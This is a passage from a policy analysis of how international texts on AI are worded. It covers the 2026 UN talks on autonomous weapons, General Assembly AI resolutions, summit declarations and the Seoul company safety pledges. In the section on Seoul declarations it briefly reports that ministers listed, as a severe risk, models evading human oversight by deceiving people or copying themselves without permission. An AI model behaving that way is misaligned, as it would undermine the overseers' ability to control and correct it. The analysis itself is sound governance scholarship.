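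The terms predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability were not in the December text, so Human Rights Watch was partly comparing the adopted report with a later draft when it listed what had been lost. The terms had been added by the 7 July draft. In an August working paper on that draft, the International Committee of the Red Cross said they helped put the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice (ICRC, 2026). On 3 September the chair acknowledged that some delegations saw no shared interpretation of the terms, and he added text to explain what each required. The delegations' complaint about vagueness was reasonable, but the group deleted the terms from the adopted report after the chair had tried to define them. According to the chair, the report still requires that people can understand how the weapons will be used and what effects to expect.

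The December draft covered design and development, which would have made engineers and procurement officials consider the rules from the beginning. With those references cut, most of the rules apply only when somebody uses a weapon. The text keeps the legal review of new weapons, which still applies before deployment.

Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on these cuts. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarises a Washington Post investigation based on documents and three people familiar with the closed talks. The investigation found that diplomats from the two countries spent nearly 15 hours revising the report on the last day. They removed the words "predictable" and "reliable", the reference to ethics, and a requirement for people to review targets that AI had identified. Each of the two delegations had about ten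 legal experts, nearly double the number that many other countries sent. Austria later complained, without naming countries, that "a few delegations" had made "fundamental changes" at the last minute.

A day earlier, several governments had warned against this. Switzerland called the revised draft a minimum and said that further deletions would jeopardize the whole package. Brazil said that more dilution would be "untenable", and Belgium said the text should only be strengthened from there. All three then let the weaker report pass. They had the same problem as the ambitious governments in van Elteren and Kleshnina's model, which threaten to reject a weak text but prefer it to no text. Russia and the United States could expect governments to accept a weakened text again in November.

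### How Turkey accepted "must"

The December draft used "must" in four paragraphs, three of them on accountability. By the last evening, the word appeared in at least six paragraphs, according to the list Turkey read out. Stronger verbs became more common even as the text lost some of its content. This is possible because drafters can use "must" to restate a duty that already exists, whereas treaties normally use "shall" to create one.

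According to the United Nations transcript for 4 September, Turkey said that each "must" in the text applied to a state only to the extent of that state's own obligations, and it gave legal reviews of new weapons as an example. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful. Germany is a party and Turkey is not, so the sentence on legal reviews repeats a duty Germany has under the treaty but may require nothing of Turkey unless another rule already does.

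Turkey also guarded against acquiring a new duty under customary law, the rules that arise from general practice which states regard as legally required. If every government accepts that states "must" review new weapons, lawyers may later cite the sentence as evidence of such a rule. Turkey put on record that accepting the wording did not mean acknowledging that it reflected settled customary law. India, Israel and the United States are also outside the Protocol, so they could adopt the same reading. The American delegate had said the day before that the legal wording was delicate because states belong to different treaties.

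The rest of the statement narrows particular clauses. Turkey read the limit on changing a weapon's mission without human approval as allowing autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters a person had approved beforehand. It said human control need not be constant or direct. It added that the report should not affect legitimate research and industrial activity or require anyone to share source code or training data.

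The chair promised to record the statement, and no delegation spoke against it. Turkey could therefore allow firm language without accepting that it changed Turkey's obligations. Reservations like this let a government protect itself without softening the text, so a veto is less likely to lead to vague wording. But this option did not satisfy every objector, as the last-day deletions show.

### The dispute over new rules

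Russia told the September preparatory meeting that existing law, including humanitarian law, fully applies to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. It argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. It accepted that people must keep control of the weapons, but wanted each state to decide how. According to a March Reuters story carried by ThePrint, the United States also holds that existing law is enough. Its comments on the September draft were more technical. It wanted the text to state existing legal principles accurately and clearly mark anything that was not law.

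Turkey objected partly to the form of the outcome, which it wanted to record where governments already agreed. In 2025, Israel objected more narrowly to the range of weapons under discussion, insisting on the word "lethal".

Austria replied to Russia that leaving control to each state would produce a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" and undermine the law that Russia says is sufficient. In den Bosch told Reuters of another argument for new rules, that humanitarian law places duties on states and people but not on machines, which may leave gaps in accountability. The December draft partly addressed this by stating that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. It is less clear how a court would show that a commander should have foreseen what an autonomous weapon did. Requiring systems to be predictable and traceable would help, but the group deleted those words, among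 others.

Autonomous weapons could plausibly reduce harm in some uses, but that isn't an argument against every rule. A requirement to test a weapon's reliability would favour the accurate systems that Russia has in mind. The argument is stronger against a general ban, which the draft did not contain. The ICRC wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but it considered the July draft, which had no such ban, a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations.

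### The Review Conference, 16–21 November 2026

The parties met in November to decide what to do with the report. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that the conference opened with a dispute over the rights of observers. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating binding rules. According to Løvold, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within one year.

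| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Square brackets around all the operative parts, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
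| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that criticised the outcome, and his account is the only source here for the intermediate wordings. News reports confirm the outcome. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, reports that the countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) likewise reports that the resulting regulations could be binding or optional.

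The "framework protocol" was a new label that seemed to offer both a treaty and room for manoeuvre. Løvold reports that hardly anyone knew what it meant, since the CCW is already a framework convention with protocols attached. The later phrases are easier to understand, and an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" lets each side hope that the elements it prefers will be the important ones.

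Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", even though the full title of the CCW begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions". Without "prohibitions and restrictions", the mandate no longer indicated what the instrument should contain.

The verb "elaborate" is more ambiguous than critics of the outcome suggest. In 2019 the General Assembly, on Russia's initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and that committee negotiated a binding treaty. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons can cite this precedent, although the cybercrime mandate specified a convention and the CCW's mandate specifies only an instrument.

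The majority may also have made its concessions in a poor order. Delegates told Løvold that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions to accept any negotiations. If so, dropping the promise of a binding protocol could not have saved the word "negotiate", which the majority also lost. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, nevertheless called the result a "significant achievement", and the new mandate keeps the subject on the agenda with a date attached.

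### Why no vote settled the matter

The CCW's members have written the consensus requirement into each step of these talks, beginning with the 2023 mandate. The September report recommended that the Review Conference decide "by consensus" on future work, and the November mandate repeats the phrase. Even if the members found a way to vote on some point, an objector could argue that they had already agreed not to.

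The Convention gives a majority somewhat more power than this practice suggests. Under Article 8, any party may propose a new protocol, and if a majority of the parties agree, the UN must convene a conference to consider it. The 70 parties that supported negotiations would have been enough. However, such a conference must adopt protocols in the same manner as the Convention, which states adopted by consensus in 1980. A majority could therefore force a conference to meet, but a single state might still be able to veto the protocol.

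A new protocol would bind only the states that joined it, so Russia could have avoided new legal duties by letting the others negotiate and staying out. Its veto gave it influence over whether a rule would exist at all, and over whether other countries could later use that rule to criticise its weapons.

Supporters of a treaty had their own reasons to avoid a confrontation. The CCW includes the main military powers, and Russia said discussing the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive. The United Kingdom wanted to preserve the consensus reached in September, and China wanted a mandate that everyone could accept. Governments that want to go ahead without the objectors can turn to the General Assembly, where large majorities have voted for resolutions on these weapons, or negotiate separately, as others did to ban landmines in 1997. Løvold concludes that they will now have to take one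 of these routes.

### The precision checklist, before and after

The checklist gives a less simple result than the complaints about watered-down texts would suggest.

| Question | Rolling text, December 2025 | Report, September 2026 | Mandate proposed in November | Mandate adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | States (1) | States (1) | Parties to the CCW (1) | Parties to the CCW (1) |
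| What must they do? | Keep "context-appropriate" control (0) | Keep "control and human judgment" (0) | Negotiate a binding protocol (1) | "Elaborate" an "instrument" (0) |
| Above what threshold? | Unclear when people choose the target (0) | Systems that choose among targets (1) | The same systems (1) | The same systems (1) |
| By when? | No date (0) | No date (0) | 2028 (1) | 2028 (1) |
| Who checks? | No outside body (0) | No outside body (0) | Nobody (0) | Nobody (0) |
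| What follows a breach? | No agreed penalty (0) | No agreed penalty (0) | Nothing (0) | Nothing (0) |
| Score | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The September report scores higher than the rolling text because of its definition. Most of what the expert group lost was scope, which the checklist does not measure. In November the parties lost only one point, but it was the point for stating what they had to do.

Concern about legal force explains more of this vagueness than uncertainty about the technology does. France and Portugal reminded the group that it was not writing a treaty, but some delegations still refused "shall", presumably because they expected a later treaty to copy the report. Uncertainty about the technology might account for the trouble over "explainability", but it explains little else, since the group managed to define the weapons themselves and delegations could choose between "negotiate"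 and "elaborate" without knowing how AI will develop.

The veto is much harder to separate from the power of the governments using it. Austria had the same formal right to block as Russia, but blocking would have left Austria with no text, an outcome Russia could accept. Armenia asked for a reference to the risks of arms transfers and did not press the point when the revised draft left it out. Turkey is the closest example of a middle-sized state winning its own concessions. It called certain qualifiers in the report's recommendations essential to its consent, and the chair reworded several paragraphs to allow for states' differing legal obligations. But the United States had asked for care on the same point, so Turkey might not have got this wording on its own.

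## United Nations General Assembly resolutions on AI, voted and unvoted

Neither Russia nor the United States can block a text in the UN General Assembly, so its AI resolutions offer a partial test of whether wording becomes vaguer because of the veto or because of the power of the governments that use it. Since 2023 the Assembly has adopted some AI resolutions without a vote and others by a recorded majority, over the objections of one or both countries.

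The test is only partial because any member can ask for a recorded vote, and a text passes without one only if nobody asks. Sponsors can therefore fall back on a vote even when drafting a text that ends up not needing one. A state may also object for reasons that have little to do with the subject. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) describes a November vote in which a text on sand and dust storms passed by 179 to 3. The United States could not support the text because it referred to meetings hosted in Tehran.

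These resolutions give reasons in a preamble and set out actions in operative paragraphs. By convention, the verb that opens each operative paragraph depends on whom the Assembly is addressing. The Assembly "decides" matters within its own control, such as creating a panel, and "requests" reports from the secretary-general. It generally cannot give orders to states, so it "calls upon", "urges" or "encourages" them.

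### Texts that passed without a vote

The Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, 78/265, in March 2024 (UN News, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, 2024). The United States led the drafting. The resolution promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and covers only non-military systems. Its firmest paragraph calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law or that pose "undue risks" to human rights. But each government can decide for itself which risks are undue, and nobody has the job of checking.

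Six months later the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of pledges on digital technology annexed to a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. That day, Russia proposed amending the Pact to address non-interference in states' domestic affairs. Russia could have held up the whole package in a body that decides only by consensus, but the Assembly can vote. The Republic of the Congo moved to take no action on the amendment, and the motion passed by 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions. The Assembly then adopted the Pact without a vote, even though a majority had just outvoted Russia.

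In the Compact's AI section, governments agreed to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but did not settle the panel's size, its members' terms or the date of the Dialogue's first meeting. Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), supplied these details in August 2025. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years and publish one summary report a year. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, in Geneva in 2026 and in New York in 2027. The commitment therefore became much more precise in eleven months, without a vote.

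Some wording became firmer during the talks. An early version, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), encouraged candidates for the panel to disclose conflicts of interest, but the final text requires them to. The limits on nationality and affiliation were also late additions.

The exclusion of military AI also became clearer. At first the draft only mentioned that the Compact dealt with the non-military domain. In the third revision, published in June, the resolution "focuses on" non-military AI, which might have left the panel free to discuss weapons in passing. The July revision limited the activities of both the panel and the Dialogue to the non-military domain, and this wording survived. The drafters made the text clearer by narrowing it, as the Antarctic negotiators did with their protected areas. The line is still hard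 to apply to general-purpose AI, since hospitals and armies can both use a model that finds flaws in software.

Other provisions got looser. The early draft promised a "substantive chapter" on AI governance in a later review of the Compact and stated that the panel and the Dialogue "shall be reviewed" at the same time. In the final text, the chairs of the second Dialogue are to hold consultations on "common understandings", and the Assembly "may" consider whether to continue the two bodies. This leaves the Dialogue's future open to two readings. The Assembly decided to convene it "annually" and set no end date. But *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July 2026 discussion among AI policy specialists in which participants understood that the Dialogue had a mandate to meet only once more.

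The resolution asks very little of governments. It encourages those "in a position to do so" to support the panel and the Dialogue with voluntary contributions.

### The panel and the Dialogue in practice

The Assembly appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026. The secretary-general had recommended 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States asked for a recorded vote, though it had let the panel's creation pass without one less than six months earlier. Its delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN press release *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

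The General Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, citing the nominee's links to a leading state-owned bank. Russia, China and the United States' European allies all voted in favour (Euronews, *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*, 2026). Mexico and a bloc of developing countries regretted that the matter had gone to a vote.

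Under a consensus rule, the United States could have blocked the appointments and left the panel without members, however precise the August resolution was. A veto can therefore weaken a commitment after its adoption, when states have to fill posts or approve budgets. The drafts would not reveal this because the wording stays the same.

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, chaired by El Salvador and Estonia. Sessions covered the opportunities of AI, unequal access to it, safety, and human rights and oversight. The resolution calls for a chairs' summary rather than a negotiated text, so new commitments were never likely. António Guterres, the secretary-general, proposed a pledge on child safety and urged that all AI data centres run on renewable energy by 2030, but these were his own proposals. Tanner and colleagues summarised a discussion among specialists,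 some of whom saw a real opening for poorer countries to shape AI governance, while others found the Dialogue abstract.

The panel presented its first report there, warning that policymakers need evidence to govern AI but that clear evidence may arrive too late to act on. Its chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, chose not to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The resolution also requires the panel's reports to be "non-prescriptive".

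In the more than 1,500 written submissions made before the Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help for countries that lack computing power and skills) first. Most other groups ranked safety first. If these submissions reflect what governments want, the texts the Assembly adopted without a vote may ask little of states on safety partly because safety is not most governments' first concern, which a different voting rule would not change.

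### Texts that went to a vote

The Assembly has voted every year since 2023 on Austrian-led proposals about autonomous weapons. Its committees vote first, then the full Assembly, usually with similar results.

| Resolution | Voting body | For | Against | Abstaining | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | Full Assembly | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | Full Assembly | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
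| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | Full Assembly | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Military AI, 2025 | Full Assembly | 167 | 5 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | Committee | 115 | 8 | 44 | Russia and the United States, among others |
| Civilian AI governance, 2026 | Committee | 79 | 57 | 47 | United States, EU members, Japan and others |

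In committee, the 2025 text on autonomous weapons received 156 votes in favour and 5 against, with 8 abstentions. The 2026 text received 163 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

Between 2023 and 2025, the Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons became less demanding. In 2023 the Assembly requested a report from the secretary-general. In 2024 it mandated two days of consultations in New York, which 96 states attended. In 2025 it encouraged further exchanges without giving a date or format, and called on the parties to the CCW to "work towards completing" the draft elements "with a view to future negotiations". The strongest idea in the 2025 text is a legally binding instrument, but the resolution only notes the secretary-general's calls for negotiations on one, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support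 UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The campaign called it "extremely disappointing" that the text did not reflect most states' wish to start negotiations.

The United States voted for the 2024 text and Israel abstained, but both voted against the weaker 2025 text. Bruun and colleagues attribute the shift mainly to the new American administration, rising international tension and national positions on particular wording. Turkey abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution but co-sponsored the one on military AI the same year, so it evidently objected to something narrower than UN discussion of AI in war.

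The military AI resolution, led by the Netherlands and South Korea, is more concrete. Guterres had recommended steps towards a dedicated process on the subject. The resolution set up the three-day exchanges in Geneva, which the UN's disarmament office was to summarise for the next session. Its request to states was much looser. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the resolution urged them to pursue national, regional and global efforts to address "the opportunities and challenges" of military AI, which a state could do by holding a seminar.

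Even so, the United States voted no, although it had supported a similar resolution in 2024. Its delegation warned of a path towards "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Milder verbs would probably not have satisfied the delegation, because it objected to where the talks might lead.

The resolution on nuclear command systems came closest to setting out actions for particular states. It called on the nuclear-armed states to take immediate steps to ensure that humans keep ultimate control over the use of nuclear weapons. It had much less support than the military AI text, which the same committee approved on the same day by 166 to 5.

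### The precision checklist

The table scores the main request in the voted 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons beside two parts of the unvoted resolution on the panel.

| Question | Voted: autonomous weapons, 2025 | Unvoted: the panel's duties | Unvoted: request to states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Parties to the CCW (1) | The panel (1) | Those "in a position to do so" (0) |
| What must they do? | "Work towards completing" a set of elements (0) | Publish a summary report (1) | "Support" the panel and the Dialogue (0) |
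| Above what threshold? | No settled definition of the weapons (0) | "Non-military" AI, unclear for general-purpose models (0) | No amount (0) |
| By when? | No deadline (0) | Every year (1) | No date (0) |
| Who checks? | Nobody (0) | The Assembly hears updates but need not judge them (0) | Nobody, though contributions are public (0) |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing (0) | Nothing (0) | Nothing (0) |
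| Score | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The resolution adopted without a vote contains both the most and the least precise language of the texts here. It sets numbers and dates for bodies the General Assembly can instruct, but gives only general encouragement to states, which it cannot instruct. The military AI resolution, which was put to a vote, follows the same pattern. It is exact about a three-day meeting but vague about what governments should do domestically. The limits of the Assembly's legal powers explain this pattern better than whether there was a vote.

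### Did voting sharpen the wording?

The 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons is vague even though no single state could block it, which suggests that the veto does not fully explain vagueness. But the veto that states hold in the CCW talks in Geneva may have had an indirect effect. Stop Killer Robots describes the resolution as an attempt to support the CCW's expert group without prejudging its outcome. Governments that hoped to win over Russia and the United States in Geneva had a reason not to go much further in New York than those two countries would accept.

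Under a simple majority rule, the resolution would still have passed if 78 of its 164 supporters had voted no instead. The sponsors may have wanted a larger majority than they needed because a recommendation's weight depends on how many states support it, and on which ones. The panel's report found that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. If both countries voted against a resolution on frontier AI and lost, most of the relevant machines would be in the hands of governments that had rejected the text.

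Weak wording may not have won many votes. The autonomous weapons resolution lost its concrete next step between 2024 and 2025, yet supporters fell from 166 to 164 and opponents rose from three to six. The military AI resolution had a concrete next step and did slightly better. Scheduling a meeting therefore seems to lose sponsors almost no votes. Making demands of named states may lose them more, judging by the 44 abstentions on the nuclear resolution. This evidence is weak, though, because many governments rely on a nuclear-armed ally and might have abstained on any text that singled out nuclear states.

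Russia's resolution on civilian AI governance shows that a sponsor willing to settle for a narrow win can get a text through committee with support from fewer than half of the states taking part. The committee approved it in November 2026 by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes, following a UN press release, gives 47 abstentions, while *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, gives 42. Under the Assembly's rules, abstentions don't count towards the total, so 79 votes were enough. The full Assembly was due to consider the text in December.

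The draft affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI in development and addresses support for the panel and the Dialogue. Although the text is undemanding, it split the committee. The European Union complained that Russia was trying to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive discussions had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand objected mainly on procedural grounds. Mexico voted in favour but asked Russia and others to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue. Russia's envoy told Sputnik that Western countries were using pretexts to delay decisions, and that the draft's supporters did not want "a handful of states and corporations" dictating their digital future.

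The United Kingdom said the vote proved that the text lacked consensus. Meanwhile, Russia was insisting on consensus in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. Governments on both sides seem to value consensus most where they expect to be outvoted.

### New York and Geneva in the same autumn

The CCW's November mandate to "elaborate" an "instrument" scored 3 on the checklist, against 1 for the Assembly's 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons. The CCW produced the more precise text even though any member can veto its decisions, largely because its members were setting their own programme of work and gave it a date. The Assembly's resolution does include the word "negotiations", which Russia kept out of the Geneva mandate, but only in reference to future negotiations by others.

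While 163 states voted for the 2026 resolution in New York, nearly 100 backed negotiations on a binding ban in Geneva, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Israel joined Russia and the United States in opposing binding measures, as Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reported. Part of the gap in support comes from the CCW's smaller membership. But voting for an Assembly resolution is also a much smaller step than supporting a treaty, so the 163 votes do not show that 163 governments are ready to negotiate one.

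A General Assembly majority cannot change the consensus rule in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. It could convene separate treaty negotiations that no single state could block, as it did for the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons. None of the Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons from 2023 to 2025 convened such negotiations.

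## AI summit declarations and the companies' Seoul pledges

The AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, have no voting or consensus rule. The host government drafts a declaration, negotiates it with the governments it invited, and publishes it with the names of those that accept it, so no government has a veto.

The summit declarations are less precise than we would expect if the veto were the main cause of vague wording. The ministers' statement from Seoul in 2024 was somewhat more precise, but the next two summits dropped nearly everything in it about dangerous AI models. Companies made the firmest promises at any of the summits, also at Seoul, and three American states have since passed laws requiring some of the same things.

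### How hosts produce a summit text

Much of the bargaining happens before the leaders arrive. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that all EU delegations had voted to endorse the Paris summit's statement by the evening of 6 February 2025, before the summit opened on 10 February. On 7 February the Council's secretariat sent them the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) with a small change to the title. By then, governments mainly had to decide whether to sign.

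Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, point out that the summits have no secretariat and no system for tracking whether governments keep the promises they made at the previous summit. A new host can therefore drop an old promise without anyone having to vote against it.

But hosts also want signatures. Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026) reports that India published the New Delhi declaration a day late in February 2026, which its government said was to maximise the number of signatories. Wanting signatures gives some bargaining power to the governments that hosts most want to sign, but small states have less than they would under a consensus rule.

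### Severe risk, thresholds and testing in four declarations

At Bletchley, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China, agreed that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they resolved to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on such risks, wording that commits nobody to a particular action. They also gave developers of unusually powerful models a strong responsibility for safety, including through testing, but did not specify any tests.

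At the Bletchley summit, the UK government covered testing in a statement separate from the main declaration, *Safety Testing* (2023). Ten countries and the EU joined AI companies in that statement, but China did not. Six months later, the same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration at Seoul, published by the UK government as *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). It is mostly about cooperation, and in it the leaders only "note" the companies' new pledges.

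The next day, 27 countries and the EU went further in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which described two kinds of severe risk. A model might meaningfully help non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit, and to collaborate on guidelines for safety testing.

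The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, described this as countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", which is firmer than the ministers' own wording. China did not sign, and its absence may have made more specific language possible, but 25 of the 27 countries had already signed at Bletchley and had worked on the subject for six months since.

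The Paris statement does not contain the proposals. The version that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published has no thresholds or testing. The only specific danger its signatories promised to keep addressing was the danger to "information integrity". They commended the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments launched there. They were more specific about new projects, such as a platform for public interest AI and an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency.

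The New Delhi declaration dropped even the general references to safety. The official text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) uses "voluntary" ten times but never uses "risk", "safety", "threshold" or "frontier". Its signatories recognised "the importance of security in AI systems" and a voluntary platform for sharing tools and benchmarks.

| Text | Who signed | Severe risk | Thresholds | Testing |
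|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, with the US, UK and China | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | None | Part of developers' responsibility |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, with the US and UK but not China | Help with weapons; escape from human oversight | Plan to identify them before Paris | Plan to write guidelines together |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, with China but not the US or UK | None | None | None |
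| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, with the US, UK and China | None | None | None, apart from shared benchmarks |

The host's priorities probably explain why the Paris text has no thresholds. A veto cannot explain it, because no government could have vetoed the text. In October 2024, four months before the summit, Csernatoni (2024) observed in *The AI Governance Arms Race* that France had downplayed safety in favour of economic growth. Donald Trump had not yet won the American election, so the change of government in Washington did not start this shift. India then chose another theme for its summit, the spread of AI to poorer countries, which matters more to many governments than frontier models do.

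### Why two governments left and came back

The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign in Paris, apparently for opposite reasons. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign 'inclusive' AI declaration at summit* says the United States had reportedly raised concerns about wording said to include "sustainable and inclusive AI". The United States gave no formal explanation, but the Law Gazette took as a guide to its reasons a speech in which Vice President JD Vance warned against an "overly precautionary regulatory regime".

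The British government complained that the declaration was too vague, telling the BBC that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address national security (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). A minister repeated this explanation five months later in a letter to a member of the House of Lords (Twycross, 2025). If this was the reason, the United Kingdom would be a rare case of a government rejecting a text because it required too little.

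There are reasons to doubt this explanation. Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) includes a note limiting the Paris statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". The United Kingdom had hosted one of those summits and co-hosted the other, so it had already accepted this limit. A year after Paris, it signed the New Delhi declaration, which is no clearer about governance and does not discuss national security. A wish to stay close to Washington would explain both decisions, but the evidence for it is circumstantial.

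The United States also signed in New Delhi, as did China, which had already signed in Paris. The Indian text does not contain the words "inclusive" or "sustainable". It also omits human rights, gender equality and the UN's work on AI, all of which are in the Paris statement. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the summit that the United States totally rejects global governance of AI. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that Washington may still accept cooperation that is explicitly voluntary and non-binding, which would explain why the declaration uses the word "voluntary" so often. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the news agency AFP that American support showed the declaration was "AI-industry approved".

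The United States appears to have softened the Indian text without having a veto. It declined to sign the French text, which kept the disputed words, but signed India's, which left them out. Without successive drafts to compare, it is impossible to tell whether American negotiators asked for the changes or India had never wanted the words. The comparison also reveals little about safety, because thresholds and testing were already missing from the Paris text. The remaining 58 countries did not restore them even though the United States and the United Kingdom stayed out.

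### What the companies promised at Seoul

Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai had also joined by February 2025 (MLex, 2025). The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains three main promises.

Each company pledged to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, explaining how it manages severe risks. The framework would set thresholds at which those risks would be "intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced them. If the company could not keep the risks below the thresholds, it pledged "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

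Suppose a company decides that it would be intolerable for a model to give an untrained person substantial help in making a known biological weapon. Its tests show that a new model can do this, so it adds filters and tests again. If users can still get the help, the company must not release the model, and may have to stop developing it.

This is a serious promise, but the company makes every judgement. It chooses the threshold and the tests, and decides whether the filters are good enough. Under the commitments, it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but a company can change its approach later if it publishes its reasons. The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times. It qualifies, for example, the commitments to assess risks before and during training and to consult governments on thresholds.

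The table compares two of these promises with the ministers' plan from the same week.

| Question | Ministers: identify thresholds | Companies: publish a framework | Companies: hold back a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | 27 countries and the EU (1) | Named companies (1) | Named companies (1) |
| What must they do? | "Plan to collaborate" (0) | Publish a framework on severe risks (1) | "Not to develop or deploy" it (1) |
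| Above what threshold? | "Severe" (0) | Models that match "the most advanced" (0) | Each company sets its own (0) |
| By when? | Before the Paris summit (1) | By the Paris summit (1) | Unclear during training (0) |
| Who checks? | Nobody (0) | Nobody (0) | The company itself (0) |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing (0) | Nothing (0) | Nothing (0) |
| Score | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The companies' best score is only one point higher than the ministers', but the difference matters because anyone can check whether a company has published a document, while it is much harder to show that a minister failed to "plan to collaborate". The pledge was also shallow for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, because each had already published a framework before the summit.

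### Who kept the pledge

By late 2025, 12 of the 20 companies, including ten of the original 16, had published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other six companies, 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, had published nothing that METR counted. They include all three Chinese signatories, but also companies from France, the United Arab Emirates and the United States.

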